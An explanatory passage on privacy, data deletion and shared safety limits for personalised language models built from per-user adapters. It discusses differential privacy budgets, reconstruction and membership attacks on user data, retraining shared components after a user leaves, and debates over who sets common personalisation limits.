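In its basic form, differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) found that methods such as LoRA leak significantly less than other ways of adapting a model, but still recommends strict limits such as ε below 0.1. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing a history of ten records can change the probability of any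 outcome by at most a factor of e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7, so an adapter can learn little from a short history.

Training on phones is less private if the phones send adapter updates to a server to improve a shared component. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) shows that an attacker can reconstruct the training data from such updates.

### Deleting a user's data

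If Marta leaves the service, the developer can delete her history, her private adapter and any backups. But the developer may also have used her data to train components that other people use, such as OPPU's task adapter, the hypernetwork in Profile-to-PEFT or the features of a factorised reward. Deleting her eight-number code from LINEUP would not remove her influence on the shared factors.

The surest way to remove that influence is to retrain the shared component without her data. This takes hours for a component like the hypernetwork, so a developer would probably collect deletion requests and retrain periodically. Retraining also affects other users, because each user's code describes movement along shared directions. If those directions change, the developer has to refit every code, which requires keeping the other users' histories and creates a privacy risk of its own.

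*Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) proposes combining adapters with user proxies that the developer can delete. Deleting a proxy removes everything learned from a user only if that user's data never trained the shared adapters. A developer could ensure this by training the shared adapters only on data from volunteers who agree to its permanent use. Everyone else would then be new to the shared adapters, so the service would depend on how well those adapters work for new users.

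After deleting a user's data, the developer can repeat the membership attacks to look for remaining traces. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the data's influence is gone than retraining without the data, because a better attack might succeed.

### Limits common to all users

In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues proposed letting users adapt a model only within limits that governments and organisations set. In a 2024 *Nature Machine Intelligence* article on the benefits and risks of personalisation, they left open what those limits should be and who should decide them.

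Gârbacea proposes bounded personalisation, which separates behaviours that mainly affect the user, such as tone, from those that can harm others, such as misinformation. The line is less clear for moral and religious questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put claims based on faith or values in a separate category because evidence can't settle them. A developer would need a similar rule to decide when a model should disagree.

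The main objection is that if a few developers choose the limits, the people whose tastes already dominate pooled training may also decide what everyone else can change. Common limits are themselves a kind of aggregated preference, and Gârbacea argues against aggregating preferences. Gârbacea answers that public deliberation and a right to challenge the limits can make them legitimate, as they do for laws in societies whose members disagree about values. This is reasonable within one country, but a chatbot may serve people in a hundred, and a community with no part in the deliberation would have the same problem as one missing from the training data.

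Enforcing the limits can also be unfair. A developer could refuse to load any adapter that fails the common tests and give that adapter's user the pooled model instead. If the tests wrongly flag unusual but harmless preferences as unsafe, the users who lose their adapters will often be those the pooled model serves worst.
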